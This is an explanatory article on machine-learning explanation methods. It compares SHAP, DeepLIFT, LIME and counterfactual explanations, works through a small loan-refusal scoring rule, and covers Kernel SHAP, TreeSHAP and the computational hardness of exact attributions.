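# Feature attribution and counterfactual explanations: what SHAP and DeepLIFT say about a model's decision

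## What do the two kinds of explanation say about a decision?

Feature attribution and counterfactual explanation are two widely used ways to explain a single output of a predictive model. An attribution method assigns each input a number, and the numbers add up to the difference between the model's output and a chosen reference value. A counterfactual explanation describes changes to the input that would have led to a different outcome. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is probably the most popular attribution method. It uses a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain among players. DeepLIFT (Deep Learning Important FeaTures) is a similar method for neural networks.

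The standard example is lending, where a bank that declines an applicant because of a credit score has to explain which parts of the credit record account for that score. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) starts from this problem. Regulators also have an interest in explanations. *Managing explanations* (2025), a paper from the Financial Stability Institute, treats explainability (how far a model's output can be explained to a person) as essential to accountability, regulatory compliance and consumer trust.

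### From a model to a decision

A predictive model is a function that takes in features, which are single inputs such as an income, a pixel or a word, and returns a number called the score. In lending, the score is often an estimated probability that the borrower will fail to repay. The decision is the action someone takes based on the score, such as refusing the loan, and it usually depends on which side of a threshold the score falls. *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit* (2026) gives an example built on public credit data. A lender with a threshold of 10% considers a borrower acceptable if the estimated risk of serious delinquency over the next two years is no more than 10%. The model turns a borrower's record into points, and a total of 10 or more puts the borrower above this threshold.

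SHAP and DeepLIFT, as people ordinarily use them, explain a model's score, while a counterfactual explanation in the sense used in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han, 2020) explains the decision made using that score. The paper distinguishes the two partly by definition, since refusing someone credit is different from predicting that they will default. The distinction also matters in practice because lenders weigh the probability of default against the money at stake, and may lend to someone quite likely to default if the interest rate is high enough. Two lenders with the same model can therefore make different decisions about the same applicant, even though an explanation of the score would be identical for both.

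Both kinds of explanation concern a single decision. Martens and Provost, in *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications*, distinguish global explanations, which describe how a model behaves over all possible inputs, from instance-level explanations, which explain a single classification. A ranking of the features that matter most across all of a bank's customers would be global, and it might explain little about why the bank turned down a particular customer.

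### One refusal, explained twice

Fernández-Loría and colleagues devised a small scoring rule that works well as a loan refusal. It uses three pieces of evidence, each either present (1) or absent (0): high debt (A1), missed payments (A2) and a short credit history (A3). A higher score counts against the applicant:

score = A1 + A2 + 10·A1·A3 + 10·A2·A3

The lender refuses applicants who score 1 or more. High debt and missed payments each add 1 to the score. A short credit history adds nothing by itself, but it adds 10 for each of the other two features the applicant has. With three yes-or-no features, there are eight possible applicants.

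| High debt | Missed payments | Short credit history | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | accept |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | accept |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | refuse |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | refuse |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 11 | refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 11 | refuse |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 22 | refuse |

The applicant in question is the one in the last row, with all three pieces of evidence and a score of 22. An attribution method also needs a baseline, the input against which it compares the score. Here the baseline is the applicant in the first row, who has none of the three and scores 0. The two explanations of the refusal then look like this:

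| Kind of explanation | Explanation of the refusal |
|---|---|
| Attribution (SHAP) | high debt 6, missed payments 6, short credit history 10; total 22 |
| Counterfactual | "Without the high debt and the missed payments you would have been accepted." |

SHAP computes its three numbers by averaging each feature's effect over all the orders in which the features can be added to the baseline. Readers can check the counterfactual against the list of eight applicants. Removing both the debt and the missed payments lowers the score to 0, while removing only one of them leaves it at 11. Removing the short credit history lowers the score to 2, and removing either of the other features as well lowers it to 1, which is still enough for a refusal. The short credit history has the largest attribution but does not appear in the counterfactual, because removing it changes the score a lot without ever moving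 it across the threshold.

### Attribution as a sum

The general form of the first explanation comes from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, the paper that introduced SHAP. An additive attribution method explains one output by means of a function

g(z) = φ0 + Σ φi·zi

in which zi is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is absent, φ0 is the baseline score, and φi is the attribution of feature i. For the refused applicant the function is g(z) = 0 + 6·z1 + 6·z2 + 10·z3, which comes to 22 when all three features are present. Lundberg and Lee call g an explanation model: a simple stand-in for a model too complicated to serve as its own explanation. It stands in for the model at one input only. The 10 belongs to this applicant's short credit history, and an applicant with no other blemish would get 0 for an equally short one.

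Completeness means that the attributions sum to the score minus the baseline score. Game theorists call this property efficiency, Lundberg and Lee call it local accuracy, and *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017), the main DeepLIFT paper, calls it summation-to-delta. Completeness alone constrains the attributions very little. The numbers 22, 0 and 0 also sum to 22, so a method needs further rules to choose one division over another.

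Most models cannot compute a score with an input missing, so the method has to fill the gap, typically with a value from the baseline. Zero is an obvious choice for missed payments but not for income. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list the common options: a row of zeros, the population mean, examples from the training data, or a reference that suits the material, such as a blurred copy of a photograph. Shrikumar and colleagues advise users to ask what they want to measure differences against. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* discusses comparison with applicants who passed, whose records are real credit profiles with better scores.

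The attributions depend on which applicant we use for comparison. If we compare the refused applicant with someone who also has high debt, and who therefore scores 1, there are only 21 points to divide among the features. None of them can go to debt, because both applicants have high debt.

Attributions are measured in the units of the model's score. In a credit case study by Fernández-Loría and colleagues, SHAP calculated that the loan amount contributed roughly 2.5% of estimated default probability, on top of the average. An applicant can learn from this how much the loan amount raised the estimate, but not what smaller loan the lender would have granted. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) makes the same distinction between the two kinds of explanation, noting that attribution decomposes a prediction into contributions and does not construct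 alternative inputs.

### Two definitions of a counterfactual

The first standard definition, that of a counterfactual explanation, comes from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017). In the paper's opening example, a lender refuses a loan to an applicant with an annual income of £30,000, and the applicant learns that £45,000 would have secured it. Such an explanation lists the actual values of some variables and gives other values that would have changed the output if everything else had stayed the same. Many such explanations are true of any one refusal, since an income of £90,000 would presumably also have secured the loan. Wachter and colleagues consider the ideal explanation to be the one that changes the values least. In the vocabulary of David Lewis and other philosophers who have written on counterfactuals, it describes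 the closest possible world in which the outcome differs.

To find it they hold the trained model f fixed and look for a new input x′ that solves

min over x′, max over λ: λ·(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the applicant's actual input, y′ is the output the applicant wanted, and d measures the distance between x and x′. The first term penalizes missing the desired output, the second penalizes moving away from the actual input, and λ sets their relative weight. In practice they solve for x′, raise λ and solve again until the output is close enough to y′.

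The loan refusal shows why λ has to rise. Suppose the target is a score of 0 and the distance is the number of pieces of evidence that change. At λ = 0.1, the solution with the lowest total drops only the short credit history. The remaining score of 2 adds 0.1 × 2² = 0.4 and the single change adds 1, for a total of 1.4. But the lender would refuse that applicant too. At λ = 1, the same solution has a total of 5. Dropping the debt and the missed payments instead leaves no error and gives the lowest total, 2.

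A good deal hangs on d. Wachter and colleagues suggest, as a first choice, the weighted sum

d(x, x′) = Σ |xk − x′k| / MADk

where MADk is the median absolute deviation of feature k, the typical distance of its values from their median. A feature that varies widely in the data can then change a lot at little cost, and a few extreme values do not distort the scale. Adding up absolute changes also tends to produce solutions in which most features stay as they were, which makes the result easier to put into a sentence.

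Wachter and colleagues' test on law students shows that an unsuitable distance measure can produce an impossible counterfactual. A small neural network predicted first-year grades from race, earlier grade average and entrance-exam score, and they asked what changes would have given each student the average predicted grade. One student had a grade average of 3.7 and an exam score of 48. Under the plain squared distance, with race restricted to the two values it has in the data, the nearest counterfactual had a grade average of −1.6 and an exam score of 45.9. Grade averages span a much smaller range than exam scores, so even a large change in grade average, relative to that range, added little to the distance. When they adjusted the distance for the spread of each feature, the nearest counterfactual had a grade average of 3.5 and an exam score of 33.1, which a real student could have.

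The second standard definition, from Martens and Provost, uses sets rather than distance. They studied a classifier that marks web pages as adult content so that advertisers can avoid them. An explanation is a set of words on the page such that removing all of them changes the classification, but removing only some of them does not. For one page, the set had six words, including "welcome" and "enter", which fit the notice on the front page of an adult site. Martens and Provost call such a set minimal because no part of it is enough to change the classification, but a different explanation of the same classification may be shorter.

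Fernández-Loría and colleagues extend this definition from words to features of any type. Instead of deleting words, they replace the values of a set of features with predetermined values, such as population means. The set must be causal (replacing its values changes the decision) and irreducible (no smaller part of the set changes it). They give three such explanations for one refused credit applicant: the loan amount was above average, the annual income was below average, and a pair of credit-score features were below average. Setting the features in any one explanation to their averages would have reversed the refusal. SHAP, in contrast, produces a unique explanation of an output, whereas counterfactual methods may produce several, as *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) also notes.

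The two definitions agree on the three-feature loan refusal. The lender accepts only two of the eight possible applicants, and neither has high debt or missed payments. Only one of them has a short credit history, and that one is nearer to the refused applicant whatever positive weight the distance gives each change.

The wording of a counterfactual matters when features take many values. Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, distinguish two basic forms. The first is "if it were not the case that E", where E is something in the actual input, as in the sentence about debt and missed payments. The second is "if it were the case that E", where E is something new, such as an income of £45,000. The two forms are equivalent for yes-or-no features, since giving up one value means taking the other. They differ for income, because an income other than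 £30,000 could be £31,000, which would not change the decision if the nearest income that does is £45,000. Amgoud and Cooper find that nearly all existing methods produce a weak version of the second form, in which the new values change the decision for this applicant but not necessarily for anyone else.

### Two lines of research

The mathematics behind SHAP comes from Lloyd Shapley's 1953 paper on games with many players. Between 2008 and 2010, Robnik-Šikonja, Kononenko, Štrumbelj and others published methods that score each feature's contribution to an individual prediction. For neural networks, Simonyan and colleagues turned gradients into "saliency maps" of images in 2013, and Bach and colleagues proposed layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes credit backwards through the network, in 2015. *Not Just a Black Box*, the first DeepLIFT preprint, followed in May 2016. A year later,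 Lundberg and Lee showed that six existing methods shared the additive form: DeepLIFT, layer-wise relevance propagation, three methods based on Shapley's work, and LIME, which fits a simple linear model around one input.

Research on counterfactual explanations began as a criticism of early attribution methods. Martens and Provost (2011), in *Explaining Documents' Classifications*, a working paper that became a journal article in 2014, studied documents whose vocabularies ran to tens of thousands of words or more. In the article, they argued that a list of contributions that long is almost useless to a reader, and that even the top of the list does not show which combination of words led to the classification. Wachter and colleagues came to the subject in 2017 from European data protection law. They acknowledged Martens and Provost's work as the closest earlier work in machine learning, but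 thought the method was tied to documents and hard to generalise to continuous quantities such as income. Fernández-Loría and colleagues, including Provost, replied that this was a mistake, and their definition with predetermined values provides that generalisation. Mothilal, Mahajan, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, observed that researchers had largely studied attribution and counterfactuals independently.

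## How does SHAP divide a score among the features?

Shapley's rule applies to games in which players join a team one at a time. It credits each player with how much the team's winnings rise when they join. That amount depends on who has already joined, so Shapley averaged it over every order in which the players could join. For the refused loan applicant, the players are the three pieces of evidence and the winnings are the score.

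### Averaging over the joining orders

We start from the baseline applicant and add the evidence one piece at a time. If the short credit history comes first, the score stays at 0. If it comes last, the score jumps from 2 to 22. Fernández-Loría and colleagues work through all six orders:

| Joining order | High debt adds | Missed payments add | Short credit history adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| debt, payments, history | 1 | 1 | 20 |
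| debt, history, payments | 1 | 11 | 10 |
| payments, debt, history | 1 | 1 | 20 |
| payments, history, debt | 11 | 1 | 10 |
| history, debt, payments | 11 | 11 | 0 |
| history, payments, debt | 11 | 11 | 0 |
| Average | 6 | 6 | 10 |

Every row adds up to 22 because every order starts at a score of 0 and ends at 22. The averages therefore also add up to 22, which is why Shapley values always satisfy completeness.

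Some of this work is repetitive. The short credit history adds 20 in two of the rows, because in both it joins an applicant who already has the debt and the missed payments, and it makes no difference which of those came first. If we group the orders by the set S of features already present, we get the usual formula for n features:

φi = Σ [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S that leaves out feature i. The value function v gives the score when only the features in a set are known. The features in S can arrive in |S|! different orders before feature i, and the rest can arrive in (n − |S| − 1)! orders after it, out of n! orders in all. With three features the weight is 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 for each set of one and 1/3 for the set of two. The short credit history therefore gets

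(1/3)·0 + (1/6)·10 + (1/6)·10 + (1/3)·20 = 10

Lundberg and Lee print this formula twice in their 2017 paper. It is correct in their description of earlier Shapley methods but wrong in their main theorem. There, the set already includes feature i, but the weights are those for a set without it. For the full set of features, these weights would require the factorial of −1, which is undefined.

### An expected score in place of a missing feature

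Since most models need a complete input, Lundberg and Lee let an expected score stand in when only the features in S are known:

v(S) = E[ f(z) | zS = xS ]

This is the average score over inputs z that share the applicant's values for the features in S. It equals the average score over everybody when S is empty and the applicant's own score when S contains every feature. The attributions therefore add up to the applicant's score minus the average score, f(x) − E[f(z)], and the baseline is now a population instead of a single applicant.

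Suppose the eight possible applicants in the loan example are equally common. Their average score is 6, which leaves 16 points to divide instead of 22. Learning only that an applicant has a short credit history raises the expected score from 6 to 11, whereas it added nothing when the baseline was the spotless applicant. Averaging over the six orders gives 4.25 points each to high debt and missed payments, and 7.5 to the short credit history.

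Real data make this expectation difficult to estimate, since few past applicants will share a given combination of values. Lundberg and Lee suggest two simplifications. One is to treat the features as independent, and fill in the missing values from the data at large without regard to the known ones. The other is to treat the model as linear too, and fill in the averages. (Researchers disagree about how to model a missing feature, and the choice can change the attributions.)

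For a linear model with independent features, the averaging over orders drops out. If f(x) = b + Σ wi·xi, learning the value of feature i shifts the expected score by the same amount whatever else is known, so

φi = wi·(xi − E[xi]), with base value φ0 = b + Σ wi·E[xi]

If a score adds 2 points for each missed payment and the population average is half a missed payment, an applicant with three missed payments gets an attribution of 2 × (3 − 0.5) = 5 for that feature. Lundberg and Lee call this Linear SHAP and credit the observation to earlier work by Štrumbelj and Kononenko. Lundberg and Lee's corollary gives the base value as the intercept b, which is right only when the products of each feature's weight and average, wi·E[xi], sum to zero, for example because the features were centred beforehand. Otherwise the base value and the attributions don't add up to the score. *On the Tractability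 of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues, 2020) states the general identity that, for any model, the attributions sum to the score minus the average score.

### Sampling and Kernel SHAP

With 20 features there are about 2.4 quintillion joining orders. Grouping them leaves 1,048,576 sets of features, and calculating the expected score for each set may itself require many runs of the model. The obvious remedy is to average over a random sample of orders. In *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*, a short precursor to the SHAP paper, Lundberg and Lee (2016) compared this sampling with a regression that estimates all the attributions at once. They developed the regression into Kernel SHAP.

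Kernel SHAP fits the additive explanation model g to the value function by weighted least squares. It minimizes

Σ π(z) · [ v(z) − g(z) ]², where π(z) = (M − 1) / [ C(M, |z|) · |z| · (M − |z|) ]

Here M is the number of features, |z| is the number present, and C(M, |z|) is the number of sets of that size. The weight π, called the Shapley kernel, is infinite for the empty set and the full set, which forces g to match the base value and the actual score exactly. With ten features, a set of one or nine has weight 0.1 and a set of five has weight 1/700, so the nearly empty and nearly full sets count most.

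In the loan example, with the spotless applicant as baseline, the six sets between the empty set and the full set all have the same weight, and we can solve the regression by hand. Two of the errors involve only the attribution for high debt, φ1. The set with high debt alone scores 1, so its error is (φ1 − 1)². The set with the other two features scores 11, and g gives it 22 − φ1, so its error is (φ1 − 11)². The sum of these errors is smallest when φ1 is 6, halfway between 1 and 11. The same calculation gives 6 for missed payments. For the short credit history, the errors are φ3² and (φ3 − 20)², and their sum is smallest when φ3 is 10. The three attributions add up to 22, as required.

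In Lundberg and Lee's tests on decision trees, running the regression on a sample of the sets took fewer model runs than order sampling to reach the same accuracy. In *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, Musco and Witter (2024) describe two refinements in the standard software. It samples each set together with its complement, the set of all the other features, and it goes through every set of a given size when the limit on model runs allows. Their own variant, Leverage SHAP, picks a set size uniformly at random and then a random set of that size. Its accuracy is guaranteed with a number of model runs that grows only slightly faster than the number of features, and in their experiments its error was about half that of the standard software. They add that Chen and colleagues have since proved accuracy guarantees for Kernel SHAP too.

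Sampling sets in pairs, each with its complement, helps because Shapley values depend only on the difference in value between the two. Anything that raises both values equally has no effect. *PolySHAP* (2026) proves that Kernel SHAP with paired samples is equivalent to a regression that also includes terms for pairs of features, so paired sampling accounts for pairwise interactions without extra computation.

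Many newer estimators fit a stand-in model whose Shapley values are easy to compute, and report those values. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) warns that if the stand-in is of the wrong type, the estimates may never reach the true values, however many times we run the original model. Linear and polynomial regressions with suitable weights avoid the problem.

Other work concerns which sets to try. *ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) uses a statistical model that estimates its own uncertainty to choose each new pair of sets based on the results from earlier pairs. This was already possible, but the bookkeeping could take hours or days, and *ShapleyOG* cuts that overhead by a factor of up to 1,634. The method beats the best fixed sampling schemes in the same total time once a single evaluation takes about a tenth of a second and a few thousand evaluations are enough.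 For much faster models, simply taking more samples may still be better.

### LIME uses hand-picked weights

Like Kernel SHAP, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2016, switches features on and off and fits an additive function to the results, but it uses different weights. LIME gives more weight to altered inputs that stay close to the original, on a scale its designers chose because it seemed reasonable. It also adds a penalty for complicated explanations. Kernel SHAP uses the Shapley kernel, which is symmetric, so a set with one feature present gets the same weight as a set with one feature absent.

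In a variant of the loan example, suppose we halve a set's weight for each absent feature and fit the eight scores with no penalty. The attributions are about 7.7, 7.7 and 13.3, and the base value is −8.9, which is lower than any score the rule can produce. Together they total 19.8, but the applicant's score is 22. Lundberg and Lee point out that, in general, LIME's choices violate completeness or consistency, the requirement that a feature's attribution must not fall when the model changes to rely on it more. In their 2016 comparison on a decision tree with ten features, switching from the Shapley kernel to LIME's exponential kernel reversed the direction of some estimated effects.

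### TreeSHAP

Many lenders use tree ensembles, models that add up the outputs of hundreds or thousands of decision trees. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) presents a way to calculate SHAP values for these models without sampling.

They start with a slow procedure that computes the expected score for one set S by walking down each tree. At a split on a feature in S, it follows the applicant's branch. At any other split, it follows both branches and weights them by the share of training records that went each way. Repeating the walk for every set takes time proportional to T·L·2^M, for T trees with at most L leaves each and M features. TreeSHAP instead makes a single pass down each tree and tracks what proportion of all the sets would reach each leaf. It keeps a separate tally for each set size, because the Shapley weights depend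 on size. Its running time is proportional to T·L·D², where D is the greatest depth of any tree. With 100 features and trees of depth 10, D² is 100, whereas 2^M is about 10^30. TreeSHAP took 0.08 seconds to explain one prediction of a model with 1,000 such trees.

Lundberg and colleagues described the results as exact, but Van den Broeck and colleagues gave an example in which TreeSHAP does not return the SHAP values as the 2017 paper defines them. They also proved that no repair can do so in polynomial time for expectations over the training data, unless a large class of counting problems can also be solved in polynomial time. TreeSHAP computes exact Shapley values only for its own weighted walk. Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu acknowledge in *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (2026) that, as a result, two trees that give the same output for every input can receive different attributions. A second version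 fills in missing features from a set of background records. It used to be slow because it compared every applicant with every background record, but *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (2025) describes how preprocessing makes the running time grow with the sum of the number of applicants and the number of records, rather than their product.

The original algorithm is still slow on deep trees. In *QuadraSHAP* (2026), TreeSHAP took between 27 and 1,707 milliseconds per prediction on text classifiers with trees up to 100 levels deep. Wettenstein and colleagues remove most of the dependence on depth by writing the Shapley value differently. If every other feature joins independently with probability p, the Shapley value is the feature's expected contribution, averaged over all values of p from 0 to 1. In the loan example, high debt always contributes 1 point, plus 10 more if the short credit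 history is present, so its expected contribution is 1 + 10p, which averages 6. The short credit history contributes 10 points for each of the other two features that is present, so its expected contribution is 20p, which averages 10.

For a tree, the expected contribution is always a polynomial in p, so its average can be calculated from its values at a few well-chosen points. Wettenstein and colleagues found that eight points gave results as precise as the computer's number format allows. On 12 benchmarks, their method ran between 1.06 and 10.59 times as fast as TreeSHAP on an ordinary processor. The code has been merged into XGBoost, a popular library for tree ensembles.

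### Why exact values are hard to compute for other models

A linear model has as many sets of features as any other model with the same number of features, yet its SHAP values take only one multiplication per feature, so the number of sets does not by itself make the problem hard. Van den Broeck and colleagues proved that when the features are independent, computing exact SHAP values is as hard as computing the model's average score. In one direction, adding up the attributions and subtracting the total from the actual score gives the average. In the other, they compute the average score under several altered sets of feature probabilities and solve a system of linear equations for the sums in the Shapley formula.

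An average can be very hard to compute. If a model outputs 1 for "refuse" and 0 for "accept", and all inputs are equally likely, its average output is the share of inputs it refuses. Exact attributions would therefore let us count those inputs. *The Tractability of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations over Deterministic and Decomposable Boolean Circuits* (2020) uses this argument to show that computing exact attributions is #P-hard for some classes of logical circuits, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions to any puzzle whose solutions are quick to check. Van den Broeck and colleagues show that it is also hard for logistic regression and neural networks with sigmoid units. It is easy for linear regression and decision trees, but only if the features are independent. Even a simple form of dependence between features makes it hard for linear regression.

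Approximation does not always help. For logical formulas made of alternatives, such as "(A and B) or (C and D)", *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations* (2021) rules out any efficient method that approximates every SHAP value to within a chosen percentage, under standard assumptions. Even finding out which of two features has the larger value is too hard to do efficiently in general. This does not contradict the guarantee for Leverage SHAP, which limits the overall squared error and not the percentage error of each attribution, so a small attribution can still be badly wrong in relative terms.

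*On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) maps which combinations of model and value function allow Shapley values to be computed quickly. When an ensemble adds up the outputs of its trees, exact attributions take polynomial time, either against one baseline or with missing values drawn independently of the known ones. When the ensemble outputs a class, such as "refuse", the problem is NP-hard even with one baseline. TreeSHAP's speed is therefore available for the score but not, in general, for the decision. Exact attributions are also hard to compute for neural networks with one baseline.

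Some models are exceptions because of their structure. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) lists exact methods for several kinds of model, including Gaussian processes and graph neural networks. In *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (2025), Marzouk, Bassan and Katz studied binarized neural networks, whose weights and activations are all +1 or −1. Exact values for these networks can be computed in polynomial time if the layers have limited width, but limiting the number of layers does not help.

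For ordinary networks, practitioners mostly rely on estimates from Kernel SHAP or from Deep SHAP, which adapts DeepLIFT's backward pass. *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) computes guaranteed bounds instead. It divides the sets of features into groups according to which features they include and exclude. For each group, it uses techniques developed to prove networks safe to compute a lower and an upper bound on what the feature can contribute. It then splits groups until the bounds are close enough. If the network behaves linearly within a group, the bounds coincide and no further splitting is needed.

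On standard tabular datasets, the usual exact program ran out of memory beyond 2^20 sets. Boetius and colleagues computed exact values for up to 2^25 sets, taking just over five minutes for the largest. For a network with 60 inputs (2^60 sets), they bounded each attribution to within 10% of the network's output in 13 seconds. The method failed to give tight bounds on three other datasets with fewer than 60 features, so the number of features doesn't reliably predict the difficulty. When the estimators were checked against exact values on real networks, Leverage SHAP was again more accurate than Kernel SHAP.

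### Do people divide credit in the same way?

Lundberg and Lee also tested whether SHAP matches human judgement. They explained a very simple model to participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk and asked them to divide the credit for its output.

The first model was a sickness score, which 30 people judged. A patient with both fever and cough scores 2, a patient with only one of them scores 5, and a patient with neither scores 0. For a patient with both, the first symptom counted adds 5 to the score and the second subtracts 3. Each symptom comes first in half of the orders, so SHAP gives each one (5 − 3)/2 = 1.

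The second model, which 52 people judged, was a game. Three men answer questions and together earn a dollar for each correct answer given by the highest scorer. They get 5, 4 and 0 right, so the profit is $5. If the first man joins before the second, he adds $5 and the second adds nothing. If the second joins first, he adds $4 and the first adds the remaining $1. SHAP gives them $3, $2 and $0. In both settings, Lundberg and Lee report that people's answers agreed much better with SHAP than with LIME or DeepLIFT.

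Lundberg and colleagues ran a similar study in 2018 with 34 people. In their example, a decision tree predicts a disease risk of 80 for a patient with both fever and cough, compared with an average of 20, and it splits on fever first. SHAP gives each symptom 30. An older method by Saabas follows only the order of the splits and gives fever 20 and cough 40. Participants most often split the increase equally. Some gave more to fever, and fewer still gave more to cough, as Saabas's method does.

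These studies are reasonable evidence that averaging over orders matches how many people share out credit, at least for models with two or three inputs that they can understand completely. They provide little evidence about a credit-scoring model with hundreds of inputs, where nobody has an independent intuition to compare with the attributions. For the 2017 study, the paper shows only the most common answer in each setting. Participants also had to divide a total, so the task did not test whether they would have preferred another kind of explanation, such as a change that would have led to a different result.

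People can also accept an explanation that is wrong. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (Galinkin, 2022) cites studies in which people trusted an algorithm even when its explanations were wrong or random, and one in which data scientists relied too heavily on tools such as SHAP. The attributions of 1 and 1 for the sickness score are intuitive but can mislead. They suggest that each symptom makes the patient slightly sicker, when curing either one alone would raise the score from 2 to 5.

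## How does DeepLIFT pass credit back through a neural network?

DeepLIFT uses the internal structure of a neural network to calculate every attribution in a single backward pass, whereas Kernel SHAP has to run the model many times.

Each neuron in a neural network takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the layer before, adds a constant called the bias, and applies a nonlinear function to get its activation. A common nonlinear function is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), max(0, x), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0. DeepLIFT works from the output back to the inputs, dividing credit one neuron at a time. Shrikumar and colleagues designed it to correct two faults in methods that rely on gradients.

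### Two faults of gradients

The gradient measures how fast the output changes when we change one input very slightly. Backpropagation, which is also used to train networks, computes it for all inputs at once by multiplying slopes backwards through the layers. Saliency maps use the gradient directly. A common refinement, gradient × input, multiplies the gradient by the input's value.

The first fault is saturation. Take a network with two inputs:

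h = max(0, 1 − i1 − i2), y = 1 − h

If both inputs are 0, then h is 1 and the output y is 0. If at least one input is 1, then h is 0 and y is 1. Likewise, in the loan example, either high debt or missed payments is enough for a refusal. When both inputs are 1, a slight change to either one leaves y at 1, so both gradients are 0 and neither input gets any credit. Switching off one input at a time also gives neither any credit, because y stays at 1 unless both are off.

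The second fault is that a small change in the input near a threshold can cause a large change in the attributions. Suppose a neuron computes y = max(0, x − 10). At x = 9.9, the output and gradient are both 0, so gradient × input gives x no credit. At x = 10.1, the output is only 0.1, but the gradient is 1, so gradient × input gives 10.1 to x and −10 to the bias.

### Differences and multipliers

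DeepLIFT avoids both faults by comparing two complete runs of the network, one on the actual input and one on the baseline, which Shrikumar and colleagues call the reference. Every neuron then has a difference-from-reference, Δt = t − t⁰, where t is its activation on the actual input and t⁰ its activation on the reference. DeepLIFT divides Δt among the neuron's inputs, so that their contributions C add up to it:

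Σ C(Δxi, Δt) = Δt

The multiplier is the contribution divided by the difference in the input:

m(Δx, Δt) = C(Δx, Δt) / Δx

It resembles a slope, but one measured over the whole distance from the reference to the actual input. Multipliers also combine in the same way as slopes. If the inputs xi feed a layer of neurons yj, which in turn feed an output z, the chain rule for multipliers is

m(Δxi, Δz) = Σj m(Δxi, Δyj) · m(Δyj, Δz)

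We therefore need a rule only for the multipliers between each neuron and its immediate inputs. Backpropagation combines these into a multiplier for each network input, and multiplying that by the input's difference from its reference value gives the input's attribution.

### The Linear and Rescale rules

The Linear rule covers weighted sums. If y = b + Σ wi·xi, then input i contributes wi·Δxi and its multiplier is wi. The bias b is the same in both runs, so it cancels and receives no credit.

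The Rescale rule covers functions of a single input, y = f(x), such as the ReLU. With only one input, all of Δy must go to it, so the multiplier is Δy/Δx. When Δx is very close to 0, the software uses the ordinary gradient instead, to avoid dividing by a tiny number.

For the saturated network, we take i1 = 0 and i2 = 0 as the reference. The sum inside the ReLU, 1 − i1 − i2, is 1 at the reference and −1 at the actual input, a difference of −2. The ReLU's output h falls from 1 to 0, a difference of −1, so its multiplier is −1/−2 = 0.5. The two linear steps, from each input to the sum and from h to y, both have a multiplier of −1. Each input's multiplier is therefore (−1) × 0.5 × (−1) = 0.5. Each input differs from its reference by 1, so each contributes 0.5, and the two contributions add up to the rise in y from 0 to 1. At the threshold, Rescale gives x a contribution of 0.1 when x is 10.1,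 which equals the rise in the output.

We can also write the loan rule as a small network, because for yes-or-no features the product A1·A3 equals max(0, A1 + A3 − 1):

score = A1 + A2 + 10·max(0, A1 + A3 − 1) + 10·max(0, A2 + A3 − 1)

For the refused applicant, each ReLU's input rises from −1 to 1 and its output from 0 to 1, so its multiplier is 0.5. High debt gets a credit of 1 directly and 10 × 0.5 = 5 through the first ReLU, for a total of 6. Missed payments also get 6, and the short credit history gets 5 through each ReLU, for a total of 10. DeepLIFT computes these credits in one backward pass, and they equal the SHAP values worked out by hand from six joining orders.

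### RevealCancel

Rescale does not always match the Shapley values. Shrikumar and colleagues show this with a network that computes the smaller of two numbers:

min(i1, i2) = i1 − max(0, i1 − i2)

Suppose i1 is 5 and i2 is 3, with a reference of 0 for both. The output is 3. Inside the ReLU, i1 contributes 5 and i2 contributes −3. Their sum, 2, passes through unchanged, so Rescale gives the ReLU a multiplier of 1. i1 therefore gets 5 directly and −5 through the ReLU, for a total of 0, while i2 gets 3. If we swap the two values, the smaller input again gets all the credit.

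The RevealCancel rule splits the input to a nonlinear function into its positive part Δx⁺ and its negative part Δx⁻. It then treats the parts as two players in a Shapley game and averages over both joining orders:

Δy⁺ = ½[f(x⁰ + Δx⁺) − f(x⁰)] + ½[f(x⁰ + Δx⁻ + Δx⁺) − f(x⁰ + Δx⁻)]

Δy⁻ = ½[f(x⁰ + Δx⁻) − f(x⁰)] + ½[f(x⁰ + Δx⁺ + Δx⁻) − f(x⁰ + Δx⁺)]

Here the positive part is 5 and the negative part is −3. Adding the positive part first raises the ReLU's output by 5, and adding it second raises it by 2, so Δy⁺ is the average, 3.5. The negative part has no effect if added first and lowers the output by 3 if added second, so Δy⁻ is −1.5. The first input gets 5 − 3.5 = 1.5, and the second also gets 1.5. These are the exact Shapley values, because neither input raises the minimum without the other.

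Shrikumar and colleagues call the Rescale answer misleading because it hides that both inputs matter. But it is a reasonable description of the effect of small changes. If i2 drops from 3 to 2, the output drops by 1, whereas if i1 drops from 5 to 4, the output stays the same. Resetting either input to 0 reduces the output to 0. A reader can't recover all of these facts from "0 and 3" or "1.5 and 1.5" alone.

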